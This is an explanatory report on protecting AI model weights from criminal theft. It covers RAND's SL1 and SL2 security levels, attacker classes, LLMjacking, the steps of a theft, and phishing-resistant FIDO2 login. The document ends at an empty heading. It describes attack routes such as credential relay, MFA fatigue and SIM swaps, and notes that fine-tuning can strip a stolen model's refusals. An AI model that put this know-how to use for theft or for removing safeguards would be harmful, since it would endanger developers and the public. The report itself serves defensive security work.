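# Baseline security for AI model weights against criminals and opportunistic attackers

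## What are model weights, and which criminals might steal them?

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learned in training. A language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, converts text into numbers, combines these with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each word or part of a word that could come next. Before training, the weights are random and the output is nonsense. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time over an enormous body of text until the predictions become good. The developer then has the weights as a set of files. Anyone who copies the files has the model, and the developer may not notice the theft because the originals are still there.

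Baseline security for model weights means the ordinary controls that a careful company applies to any valuable data, such as logins that need more than a password, prompt software updates and limits on who can open which files. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a May 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, is a common yardstick. It sets out five security levels, each matched to a stronger class of attacker. The baseline is the lowest two, SL1 and SL2, which RAND expects to stop amateurs and most professional opportunists. Organised criminal gangs are in the next class up. How much this matters depends on what the weights are worth to a criminal and how a theft would happen.

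### How large the weights are and where they sit

The size of the files depends on the number of weights and the number of bits the developer uses to store each one. A model with one trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes (GB) at 4 bits per weight and 2 terabytes at 16 bits. RAND (2024) put the frontier models of the time, meaning the most capable ones, in the terabytes. That is a lot of data to move out of a company unnoticed, but a pocket-sized drive can hold the 500 GB version, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer it in about 67 minutes. Developers who compress their weights to make a model cheaper to run also reduce the amount of data a thief has to move.

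Developers need many copies of a model's weights, which makes the weights harder to guard than a single copy would be. RAND lists five environments in which a model needs protection: training; research, where staff keep modifying trained models; internal use; the public service, which customers reach over the internet; and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Training alone produces several versions, because developers save the weights at intervals as checkpoints, and backups add more copies. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, count checkpoints among a developer's sensitive assets because they represent months of computing. They also point to the cloud companies that host models for developers.

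Encryption protects stored copies of the weights, but machines have to decrypt the weights to run the model. A service open to the public therefore keeps decrypted copies in memory around the clock.

### What a thief gains, and what limits the gain

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of developing the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, and Gekker and colleagues value the research behind 2026 model weights in the billions. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process), according to a 2024 RAND estimate.

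A thief who runs a stolen model on their own machines also avoids the developer's usage fees and supervision. The developer of a hosted model charges customers by use and can watch for abuse, block requests and close accounts. The stolen model will still refuse some requests, because its developer trained it to, but a short round of further training (fine-tuning) can remove the refusals. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, said the field learned this from the 2023 leak of Meta's Llama model, in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

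A thief could make money from stolen weights by selling the files, renting out access to the model, or threatening to publish the weights unless the developer pays, as ransomware gangs do with other stolen data.

Running a stolen model takes hardware and technical knowledge, which reduces these gains. A 500 GB model needs seven AI chips with 80 GB of memory each, a common size, just to hold its weights, plus working memory for every conversation. The thief must also know the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, though much of it can be inferred from the weights. Nevo called such needs "fairly small potatoes" compared with the cost of training. They are still a large obstacle for a hobbyist with a thousand dollars, though not for a gang with a million.

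Buyers are also scarce. A rival company that bought stolen weights would risk prosecution and would have to hide the source from its own staff. A buyer also cannot be sure that the seller will not sell the same files again, or that someone will not post them online, which would reduce their price to nothing.

Rodriguez asked Nevo whether the next generation of models would soon make a stolen one worthless, and Nevo said it depends on the use. A thief who wants to resell the model has to do so quickly, but one who wants it for a harmful task it can already do can still use it after a better model comes out.

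Most of these limits don't apply to extortionists or to attackers who don't want money. Extortion requires no chips and no buyer except the victim. Nevo described amusement, doing it "for the lols", as a surprisingly common motive among less capable attackers. If they put a model online for fun, they damage the developer's secret as much as if they had done it for revenge.

### The attackers

RAND sorts attacks into five classes by operational capacity (OC), its term for the combination of people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. Three of the classes cover criminals.

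| Class | People | Time and budget | Starting position | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited security skills | Several days, up to $1,000 | No attack infrastructure, no access | A teenager who runs downloaded attack scripts against many websites |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure, no access | A freelance hacker who combs public code for leaked keys |
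| OC3, crime syndicates | Ten experienced professionals | Several months, up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access | A large ransomware gang |
| OC3, insiders | Often one employee, with far fewer means | Varies | Legitimate access to sensitive systems | A researcher who decides to take the model |

An operation's class depends on the effort behind it. A famous gang that spreads low-effort attacks across thousands of companies is running an OC2 operation, but if it targets one company for months, that operation is OC3. Insiders are in the same class as syndicates because robust defence against either costs a comparable amount, although the measures only partly overlap. OC4 and OC5 operations are run by states and their intelligence services, so they are not criminal theft in the sense used here.

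Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study of how to protect developers' research know-how, reprinted RAND's 2024 attacker classes unchanged. But Gekker and colleagues report that AI tools now speed up the search for software flaws and shorten attacks. One person with a thousand dollars and ten professionals with a million can therefore both do more than they could in 2024.

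### LLMjacking: stealing the use of a model

The best evidence of how much criminals want AI concerns the theft of access to models rather than the theft of weights. The security company Sysdig uses the word LLMjacking for the unauthorised use of cloud-hosted large language models (LLMs) through stolen credentials or exposed access points, and says it emerged in May 2024. The name echoes cryptojacking, in which criminals mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

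By late 2026 LLMjacking had become a trade. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Google's incident-response business Mandiant, draws on break-ins that Mandiant investigated that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Its main figures, quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), are fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million at some victims before anyone cut off the access.

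The intruders usually start with a stolen key or token for a company's cloud account. Some of these keys come from public pages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that they then raise their privileges and look for more credentials. In several cases the victim had never used the cloud provider's AI models, and the intruders switched them on. One group made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours.

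*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes how middlemen bundle stolen keys into gateways, which Google's analysts call "LLM Mixers", and sell access through them. One such service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while a single victim's bill reached almost $1 million. At that price, a seller would need more than 16,000 monthly payments to take in $1 million, but the seller's costs are close to nothing. Google expects criminals to prefer LLMjacking to cryptojacking from now on.

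This trade gives most criminals less reason to steal weights. A customer can pay sixty dollars for a month's use of a current model on someone else's hardware, then switch to a better one when the developer releases it. Criminals who want privacy can instead download open-weight models, whose developers publish the files. These models are good enough for commercial products. According to Greig, the software company Notion used them in its product through Fireworks, a hosting company that criminals breached in October 2026. A fraudster who needs convincing emails has little reason to spend months inside an AI laboratory's network.

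These substitutes don't give criminals everything that stolen weights would, though. Hijacked access still passes through the provider's filters, and it ends when someone notices the charges. An open-weight model can be run without supervision, but it may lack the ability that led a developer to keep a stronger model closed. A criminal who wants the strongest model without supervision has to steal the weights. The substitutes also don't make extortion less profitable, since the ransom depends on what the developer stands to lose. They therefore probably discourage OC1 and OC2 attackers a good deal but OC3 gangs less, because the gangs can pay for chips and already know how to extort.

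LLMjacking may also make weight theft more likely. Muncaster reports that some groups specialise in breaking in and others in making money from the access. A group that hunts for cloud credentials across many companies may get into an AI developer by accident. It wouldn't need to know what to do with a model if it knew somebody who would pay for the access. Google's analysts also found criminals setting up AI chips at their victims' expense, which makes the hardware problem easier to solve.

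### A theft in four steps

Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a typical case, which divides into entry, wider access, reaching the weights and copying them out.

Entry gives the attacker access to a computer or account. In Nevo's example, an employee opens a message or visits a website, and the attacker's code runs on the employee's machine. An attacker could also get in through a password left in public code or an unpatched server. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged several such routes feasible even for amateurs, because they depend more on the defender's human and process failures than on the attacker's skill.

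The first machine an attacker breaks into rarely has access to the weights, so the attacker searches it for ways into other systems. These include stored passwords, session tokens (secrets a system issues after login so that the user doesn't have to log in again) and machine credentials (keys that programs use to sign in to one another). Each may give access to another system that holds more passwords, tokens and keys.

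To reach the weights, an attacker must find a copy and gain permission to read it. They might take over the account of the program that loads the model for the public service. Encryption in storage does not stop them then, because the system decrypts the files for that program. They might also find a forgotten copy in a research folder with weaker protection.

The last step is to copy the files out, and their size helps the defender. A transfer of 500 GB in 67 minutes should stand out on a monitored network. An attacker who limits the speed to 10 megabits per second is harder to spot, but the transfer then takes more than four and a half days, which gives an alert security team more time to catch it. An insider with permission to read the weights can skip the first three steps, and may not need the network at all if they can copy the files to a drive.

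RAND asked experts how likely one operation using particular techniques would be to succeed against an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. Several of these techniques match the first three steps.

| Step | Technique | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Deceiving an employee | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Entry | Using an exposed password or key | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
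| Entry | Finding and exploiting a zero-day, a flaw with no fix yet | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Wider access | Expanding rights after a break-in | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Reaching the weights | Finding a less secure copy | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

These figures are rough judgements from 2024, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the techniques. The OC3 column gives the odds for whichever member of that mixed class is best at each technique. "Success" means only that the attacker got closer to the weights. Multiplying the figures down a column would not give the odds of a whole theft, because each figure already accounts for whether the attacker can carry out the earlier attacks it depends on.

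With wider access to the weights, the chance of theft rises steeply with the attacker's skill, so that an amateur will probably fail but a syndicate will almost certainly succeed. RAND's figures are for a single attempt, though, and opportunists less skilled than a syndicate can make up for it by trying many times. If each of twenty independent operations had a one-in-ten chance of taking the weights, there would be an 88% chance that at least one succeeded.

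## What do the two baseline security levels require?

RAND used the odds in the last table, along with other estimates, to decide what each security level should contain. SL1 consists of 26 measures, most of them familiar to office workers, such as passwords with a second factor, antivirus software and screens that lock. SL2 keeps all of these and adds 40 more, some of which are stricter versions of the first 26.

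### From attack routes to security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. From the interviews and published accounts of attacks, it compiled 38 routes to a model's weights, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to an armed break-in. Attackers had already used the great majority of them somewhere. For a few, RAND relied on experts who knew of unpublicized cases or expected the attack to emerge.

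Experts then scored the routes for each attacker class from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. RAND sent its draft scores back to the experts for comment and held workshops to debate them. The final scores are a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average. If an expert called a route infeasible but real cases showed otherwise, the researchers relied on the cases.

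RAND assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the route that the countermeasure blocks.

| Attack route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | Defence starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking software whose owner has not installed an available fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | SL1 |
| Tampering with outside code that the company builds into its own | 1 | 2 | 4 | SL2 |
| Bribing an employee or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | SL3 |

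Across the whole list, the rule requires SL1 to block ten routes and SL2 to block five more. Another 14 first become feasible for OC3 attackers, and only states have much chance of succeeding with the rest. The baseline is therefore meant to block fewer than half of the routes.

A score of 1 doesn't mean an attack will fail, though. Each score is for a single operation, and the rule doesn't account for how many opportunists may try the same route.

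The rule is also a little circular for SL1. RAND uses amateurs' scores to help decide what SL1 should contain, but those scores assume the victim already has SL1 protection, so they show what still works against it. RAND has no scores for attacks on a company at SL2, so the expectation that SL2 stops most professional opportunists rests on the experts' overall judgement of the SL2 list. The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2, and disagreed more about the higher levels.

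RAND did not apply the rule mechanically, either. Planting a malicious device, such as a doctored USB stick, scores 2 for amateurs, so under the rule a defence should start at SL1. But the SL1 list has no office security, and the warning against plugging in unknown devices first appears in the SL2 staff training. The researchers also considered how measures work together and how many layers of defence a company needs, and they adjusted the lists over several rounds with the experts.

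### The two lists side by side

| Control family | SL1 | SL2 | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Password plus a text message or app; one central sign-on | Security keys for sensitive systems; enforced rules for strong passwords | The second factor becomes much harder to steal |
| Access rights | A few predefined roles, each with the least access it needs | The security team tracks the rights of people, devices and programs and removes those no longer needed | Rights shrink when needs do |
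| Storing weights | Mostly in cloud data centres; encryption on a best-effort basis | Only on servers, with stronger encryption and managed keys | Laptops may no longer hold weights |
| Logs and copies | A record of which account opened the weights and when | A record of every sensitive action that nobody can edit; controls on copies or regular searches for them | The company knows where its copies are |
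| Software updates | Deadlines for installing updates | Shorter deadlines; devices that miss them lose access | The company enforces the deadline |
| Devices and networks | Antivirus, firewall, screen locks, modern hardware | Encrypted disks and traffic, email filtering, a view of every device, a separate guest network | Protection covers every device |
| Suppliers | A check on the reputation of important software | A security review of every new supplier | Services count as well as software |
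| Staff training | Once, on joining | Regular and mandatory, with phishing drills | The company tests what people learned |
| Buildings | The cloud provider guards its data centres | Guards, cameras and alarms at the offices too | The developer's own premises count |
| Testing | A review by the company's own team | Outside penetration tests and a bug bounty | Outsiders look for flaws |
| Incident response | Basic ability, perhaps one person | A funded, qualified team on call at all hours | Help is available at night |
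| The model itself | Nothing | Hidden text before the user's input; training on known attacks | Defences specific to AI appear |

The security keys at SL2 use FIDO, a set of open standards for logins that a fake website cannot copy. RAND considers the two defences in the last row less reliable than most of the others because research on them is at an early stage.

The levels differ mainly in how far the company relies on trust. At SL1, it tells employees to keep sensitive data on company systems and trusts them to do so, while at SL2 it checks that they do or sets up the systems so that they can't easily do otherwise. At both levels, RAND advises most companies to buy standard security products, since a home-made login system is more likely to add new flaws than to fix known ones.

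### Staff training and phishing drills

At SL1, a company trains new employees when they join, on topics such as passwords, multi-factor login and remote work. At SL2, everyone must take the training, and it recurs. It covers how attackers deceive people, how to protect passwords and keys, and how to report anything suspicious. Employees also learn never to plug an untrusted cable or device into a work computer, because even a cable can give an attacker full remote control of the machine. RAND cites one that sells for $180.

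People who manage weight storage receive extra training on configuration errors, since one wrong setting can open a private folder to outsiders. Honest mistakes like this and careless habits account for much of the risk from a company's own staff.

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get someone to reveal a password or run malicious software. In a phishing drill, the company's security team sends employees the kind of message an opportunistic attacker might write and retrains anyone who falls for it. A drill can also measure how quickly someone reports the message. That may matter more than how many people click, because an early report lets the team block the sender and reset passwords before the attacker uses them.

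Training can't prevent every mistake. If only 1% of employees still followed a malicious link, an attacker who emailed 500 of them could expect five to do so. So the other controls have to work even after someone has been fooled. At SL3, RAND wants companies to rely less on people's judgement, for instance by disabling links in emails from outside the company.

### Office security

The SL1 list covers the cloud provider's data centres, where guards keep strangers away from the servers, but not the developer's own offices. At SL2 the offices need guards, cameras and alarms, which the landlord may provide. But the developer must own and manage the ID readers on doors to secure areas, so it decides whose badge works and can cancel one immediately. Employees must also shred work papers.

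These measures are mainly useful against someone who walks in and plugs in a device or picks up an unlocked laptop. RAND's experts gave both amateurs and professional opportunists a 20–40% chance of planting a device, and crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) a 60–80% chance. For direct physical access to sensitive systems, they gave amateurs and opportunists no more than 20%, and OC3 attackers 40–60%. Guards and door readers are therefore worth having at SL2, but the greater physical threat comes from attackers SL2 isn't designed to stop.

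SL2 also includes rules for remote work, since a locked office doesn't protect an employee who works from a café. Employees may not use work devices for personal activities, share them, or reach the company network over unprotected Wi-Fi. An employee's own computer is harder for the company to control. RAND cites the breach of the password manager company LastPass, which began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had issued a fix more than two years earlier.

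### Penetration tests and bug bounties

A company at SL1 checks its own security for flaws at least once a year. At SL2, an accredited outside firm must also review the system and run a penetration test before the company considers it secure.

In a penetration test, the firm tries to break into the company's systems with its permission. The two sides first agree which systems the testers may attack and how. The testers look for weak points, exploit them to see how much access they give, and report what they find. The company then has to fix the flaws, and a second test can show whether the fixes work.

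A clean result only covers the systems the testers attacked, on the days they attacked them. The testers would miss a forgotten copy of the weights on a server outside the agreed scope. RAND does not say how often to repeat the outside test at SL2, although an AI developer changes its systems all the time. The test is also much easier to pass than the SL3 tests, in which an elite team has a large budget, the company's source code and an employee's login.

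A bug bounty fills part of the gap between tests. The company publishes rules, invites anyone to look for flaws, and pays those who report them. The search can continue all year, and it attracts people with skills the testing firm may lack. But outsiders usually see only what faces the internet, such as the company's website and its public AI service, while the weights are stored several systems further in, so a bounty is more likely to reveal a way into the company than the rest of the route to the weights. The company also has to sort good reports from bad ones and repair the flaws.

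### Incident response at all hours

At SL1, the security team may be a single person. RAND expects that person to be able to spot and contain a simple breach, restore the affected systems, and then use the logs to find and fix the flaw. At SL2, the company needs a qualified team, in-house or hired, that can respond at any hour. It must fund the team adequately and decide in advance how people detect threats and whom they tell. The company also reports known or suspected severe breaches to law enforcement.

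The hours when alarms are monitored matter because a thief with a fast connection can copy a model in little more than an hour. If an alarm goes off on a Friday night and nobody reads it until Monday, staff can only investigate the theft. A responder who cuts the connection after 15 minutes prevents more than three-quarters of the data from being copied.

At SL2, the company records every sensitive action and can review the records later, but RAND leaves automatic detection of unusual activity around the weights, such as a jump in outgoing data, to SL3. General security products may catch some thefts at SL2, but a company could meet the SL2 requirements and have a team on call all night that is never alerted to a theft.

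### What each level can stop

Although SL1 should stop most amateurs, RAND warns that it is not reliable against "all but the most trivial attackers". An amateur has a fair chance of deceiving an employee, but the attack usually fails because the amateur lacks the skill or patience for the later steps. Stopping an attacker with more of either requires a stronger defence.

SL2 works only if the company protects every route to the weights, because extra effort on one doesn't make up for a gap in another. A developer could require security keys at every login and still lose its weights through a copy that a researcher forgot about. RAND recommends dealing with the most common attacks first, which makes email security, password rules and multi-factor login early priorities. It also stresses keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on knowing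 where the weights are, and forgotten servers are hard to account for.

SL2's threat model excludes insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at this level. Only relevant employees may access sensitive assets at SL2, but this can include the full development team. Logs may later reveal which team member copied the weights, but they don't prevent the copying, and a person who plans to publish the files or leave the country may not care about being identified.

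Many companies probably have much of the baseline in place already, though nobody is required to check. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the lower-level measures closely match practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing".

### A reference point rather than a standard

RAND offers the levels as information for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance scheme. A company can reach similar protection by other means. A company's claim to meet SL2 is its own assessment, and two companies could mean rather different things by it.

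In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven American compliance schemes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found four essential elements: a capable body to run the scheme, security requirements, checks that companies meet them, and penalties or other means of enforcement. The RAND levels could serve as a draft of the requirements, but the other three elements are missing. A developer's claim to meet SL2 therefore shows which attackers it is preparing for, but is weak evidence that it would stop them.

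### Two other baselines

In April 2024, a month before the RAND report, seven security agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, led by the US National Security Agency (NSA), published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. It is mainly for organisations that run someone else's model on their own premises or in a private cloud. Like SL2, it recommends phishing-resistant login, encryption, staff training and outside penetration tests. It also recommends two-person control of privileged access to the weights, storage in a restricted zone or vault, and monitoring of user behaviour to catch insiders, which resemble measures at SL3 or above. But it sets no deadlines for updates and doesn't match its advice to classes of attacker, so a reader can't tell how much of it is enough. Later joint guidance covered the AI supply chain, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply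 chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*, and the protection of models and training data, according to Daily Security Review's *U.S. and Allies Release Security Guidance to Protect AI Models from Tampering*. The UK Government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* describes a voluntary British baseline intended as the basis for a global standard.

RAND published a second baseline in February 2026. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) covers AI systems of every kind and provides an online questionnaire that suggests controls based on the user's answers. Many of its controls also appear in SL1 and SL2, including least privilege, multi-factor login, encryption, training against deception, and storage of weights on servers instead of local devices. However, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a part of the guide, ranks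 controls differently, by how much they could reduce a weighted list of threats. This ranking can help a company decide what to do first, but it doesn't show which attackers the company could then withstand. The guide also uses the word "baseline" differently. *Baseline Security Controls*, another part, includes confidential computing, which keeps data in a protected area of the hardware while a machine works on it. The 2024 report placed that measure in SL4, two levels above the baseline. The new baseline also requires multi-factor login for cloud data, but the login doesn't have to be phishing-resistant. A developer that follows the 2026 guide may therefore exceed SL2 in one control and fall short of it in another.

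## How does phishing-resistant login work, and what can still get past it?

Attackers who deceive employees often want their logins. Both baseline levels require multi-factor authentication (MFA). SL1 accepts a code from a text message or app, but SL2 requires a FIDO security key, usually a small device that plugs into the computer, for work involving the weights. Either method stops a thief who has only the password. However, an employee can still type a code into a fake website, while a FIDO key won't work there.

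### Stolen passwords and the Snowflake thefts

Most attacks on logins are crude. Microsoft reported in 2025 that more than 97% of the identity attacks it saw were attacks on passwords, mainly large-scale guessing. Almost any second factor stops these attacks.

In 2024, intruders needed only stolen passwords to take data from customers of Snowflake, an American company that stores and analyses other companies' data in the cloud. Infostealers, a type of malware that collects saved logins from infected computers, had gathered the passwords earlier. According to SecurityWeek, the attacks began on April 14 and hit accounts without proper multi-factor authentication (MFA). Mandiant traced every case it handled to a customer's own stolen credentials and found no evidence of a breach at Snowflake itself.

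Criminals had held some of the passwords since 2020. According to a later SecurityWeek report, about 80% of the accounts had a known earlier exposure, and the customers had neither changed the passwords nor restricted logins to approved network addresses. Some of the infected computers belonged to contractors who also used them for personal activities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* puts missing MFA first among the three main causes Mandiant identified.

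About 165 organisations may have been exposed, according to iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments*. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* names the bank Santander and the ticket seller Ticketmaster among the victims. The criminals offered the data for sale and extorted its owners. Records on hacking groups kept by Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA) list the arrest of a Canadian suspect in November 2024 and a US indictment over $2.5 million extorted from three victims.

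An AI developer that keeps weights in cloud storage faces much the same risk as those customers. Even if the cloud provider does its job well, an attacker can still steal the files with a valid login. A text-message code, though flawed, would probably have stopped most of these thefts, because the criminals had lists of old passwords and no contact with the people who chose them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the login rules for federal agencies, forbids routine password changes, although RAND's example rules for SL2 include a new password every several months. NIST's position is in *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the login volume of SP 800-63-4, the current edition of its guideline, published in July 2025. The chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* also forbids rules about mixing character types. It requires a password change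 when there is evidence of theft, and a check of every new password against a list of common and leaked ones. For a developer, this means watching for its employees' passwords in infostealer collections and replacing those at once. With scheduled changes alone, a password stolen the day after a change would work for months.

### How attackers get past codes and prompts

An authenticator app and the company's login server share a secret key. Each combines the key with the current time to compute a short code, typically six digits, and the server compares the results. For text-message codes, the server generates a random number and sends it to the employee's phone. NIST requires these app codes to change at least every two minutes and texted codes to expire within ten minutes.

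Guessing a six-digit code is impractical because NIST caps consecutive failed attempts at 100, which gives an attacker about one chance in 10,000. Attackers instead ask the employee for the code.

Attackers can get past one-time codes by relaying them. The employee opens a fake login page and types a password, which the attacker immediately enters on the real site. When the real site asks for a code, the fake page asks the employee for the same code. The employee types it, and the attacker uses it before it expires. Accepting each code only once doesn't help, because the attacker is the one who uses it. As NIST explains, typing a code by hand doesn't tie it to a particular login session, so the server can't tell who is entering it. Attackers can also use a ready-made relay. RAND cites EvilProxy, a phishing kit that criminals used against executives.

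Push prompts replace the code with a message on the employee's phone that asks them to approve a login. An attacker with the password can trigger dozens of prompts until the employee taps "approve" to make them stop, a trick known as MFA fatigue. It helped an intruder get into Uber in 2022, when a contractor rejected several prompts and then accepted one. NIST no longer accepts plain approval and requires the employee to transfer a number between screens, for instance by typing the number on the login page into the phone. This stops people from approving logins they didn't start, but a fake page can display the real site's number, so a relay still works.

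Login codes sent by text message have another weakness, since they go to whoever controls the phone number. In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades or bribes someone at a mobile operator to move the victim's number to the criminal's SIM card. The codes then arrive on the criminal's phone, and the employee may notice only that their own phone has lost signal. RAND cites a ring that, according to US officials, took $400 million in cryptocurrency from one American company this way. Codes by text or voice call are the only login method that NIST classes as "restricted". An organisation that uses them must accept the risk in writing, offer an alternative and plan for when they are no longer allowed. It should also check for a recent SIM change before sending a code.

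Kits that automate the relay put it within reach even of the amateurs whom SL1 is meant to stop.

### FIDO2 step by step

NIST defines a login protocol as phishing-resistant if it keeps usable secrets from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person logging in. Training and warning banners therefore don't count. FIDO2, the current version of the FIDO standards, achieves this with two mathematically linked numbers: a private key that signs messages and a public key that checks the signatures. Nobody can feasibly use the public key to sign or to work out the private key.

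Registration happens once for each site:

1. The employee logs in by a method the company already trusts and asks to add a device.
2. The site sends its name to the browser, along with a random number.
3. The device creates a new key pair for that site name alone. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the site.

Each later login goes as follows:

1. The site sends a challenge, a fresh random number of at least 64 bits. There are about 18 billion billion possible values, so the same one will practically never come up twice.
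2. The browser checks that the site name in the request belongs to the page that is actually open. It then writes down the challenge and the page's real address.
3. The device looks for a private key registered under that site name, and the employee touches the device to approve. Usually the employee also enters a PIN or gives a fingerprint.
4. The device signs a message that contains a digest of the site name, a digest of the browser's record, and a few flags, one of which shows whether the PIN or fingerprint check took place.
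5. The site checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

The browser reads the site's address from the connection itself, and the employee takes no part in comparing addresses, so even a perfect visual copy of the login page doesn't help the attacker.

The design also protects against theft from the server. With app codes, the login server holds the same secret key as the employee's phone, so a thief who copies the server's database can generate valid codes. A FIDO2 server holds only public keys, which a thief can't use to log in.

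### A worked example

Suppose a developer's staff log in at lab.example. A criminal registers lab-login.example, copies the login page, and texts a researcher a link to the copy, saying that their schedule has changed. The researcher follows the link.

| Step | With an app code | With a FIDO2 key |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher types a password on the fake page | The criminal has the password | The criminal has the password |
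| The criminal enters it on the real site | The site asks for a code | The site sends a challenge |
| The criminal passes the request to the fake page | The page asks the researcher for the code | The page asks the browser for a signature |
| The researcher tries to comply | They type the code | **The browser and device produce no usable signature** |
| The criminal completes the login | It works if the code is still valid | There is nothing to send |

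The login fails at the fourth step, and the criminal's two workarounds fail too. If the fake page requests a signature for lab.example, the browser blocks the request because the open page is at lab-login.example. If it requests one for lab-login.example, the device has no key for that name. Even if the criminal tricked the researcher into registering the device at the fake site, the device would create a separate key pair there, and its signatures wouldn't match the public key held by the real site.

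The criminal still gets the researcher's password. The company has to replace it because it may work on an older system that doesn't require a key.

A rarer attack targets the protocol itself. If someone fraudulently obtained a security certificate for lab.example and redirected the researcher's traffic, the address in the browser would be correct and the relay could work. For this reason, NIST regards channel binding, in which the device signs details of the individual encrypted connection, as safer. US federal employees' smart cards use it. Doing both is much harder than setting up a fake page, so a developer that only wants to meet SL2 can reasonably leave this risk for later.

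### The 60-second rule at SL2

RAND requires FIDO or hardware-key login for "sensitive interactions", which include opening the weights, working on code that can access them, and changing code or settings that affect the system's security. The employee must use the key for each such action, or at least whenever more than a short time has passed since the last use (RAND suggests 60 seconds).

This is far stricter than usual practice. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* sorts logins into three grades, and even the strictest, AAL3, allows a session to last 12 hours, with a recommended limit of 15 minutes of inactivity. A company that followed only NIST could let an employee log in with a key in the morning and open the weights all day without logging in again.

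The repeated touch is meant to stop an attacker who has already taken over the employee's computer. Malware can imitate a mouse click, but it can't press a button on a separate device, so it can't open the weights while the employee is away.

If touching the key allows actions for 60 seconds, malware can wait until the employee touches it for real work and then act within that time. A simple key has no screen, so the employee can't see what they are approving. The time limit covers only the start of an action, so a 500 GB copy that begins in time could run for the remaining 66 minutes without another touch, unless the company limits transfers separately. The services that load the weights can't touch a key, so they sign in with machine credentials, which need their own protection.

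### Hardware keys and passkeys

A passkey is a FIDO2 credential that can replace the password, because the device checks a PIN or fingerprint before it signs. The protocol is the same wherever the private key is stored, but where it is stored determines who else might obtain it.

| | Hardware key | Device-bound passkey | Synced passkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the private key | A separate device that the employee carries | One laptop or phone | Several devices and a cloud account |
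| Can the key leave the device? | No | No, if a protected chip holds it | Yes, by design |
| Highest NIST grade | AAL3 | AAL3, if the hardware prevents copying | AAL2 |
| After a loss | The employee needs a spare | The employee needs another registered device | The employee restores it from the cloud |
| Main added risk | Loss or theft | Loss of the computer along with the key | Takeover of the cloud account |

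Someone who steals a hardware key also needs the PIN, and NIST allows no more than ten wrong guesses in a row. Ten guesses at a random four-digit PIN have a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. When the device hasn't checked a PIN or fingerprint, the site must ask for another factor, such as a password.

A synced passkey resists fake websites as well as the others. The weak point is the cloud account that copies the key between devices, such as a personal Apple or Google account. Someone who takes over that account, perhaps through its "forgotten password" process, may be able to load the employee's passkeys onto a new phone. Some services also let users share passkeys with other people. NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* recommends encrypting the stored keys, ideally with a secret that the cloud provider doesn't know, and using managed work devices that block sharing.

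A company can distinguish synced passkeys from keys that can't leave their hardware. During login, one flag shows whether the credential can sync and another shows whether it has, and the site can refuse either. For stronger proof, the site can ask for attestation, a statement signed with the manufacturer's key that identifies the device model. The distinction matters because RAND's wording for SL2, "FIDO authentication/hardware security keys", would arguably admit a synced passkey on an employee's own phone, while the rule makes most sense with keys that can't leave their hardware. For email and other everyday systems, synced passkeys are still much better than codes, and employees who find them convenient are less likely to look for a way around them.

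An employee can also use a passkey on a phone to log in on a laptop by scanning a code on the laptop's screen. An attacker could show such a code on a fake page to get the victim's phone to approve a login on the attacker's computer. To prevent this, the phone and the computer must detect each other over short-range radio such as Bluetooth, so a criminal in another city can't complete the login from their own computer.

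### The evidence for security keys

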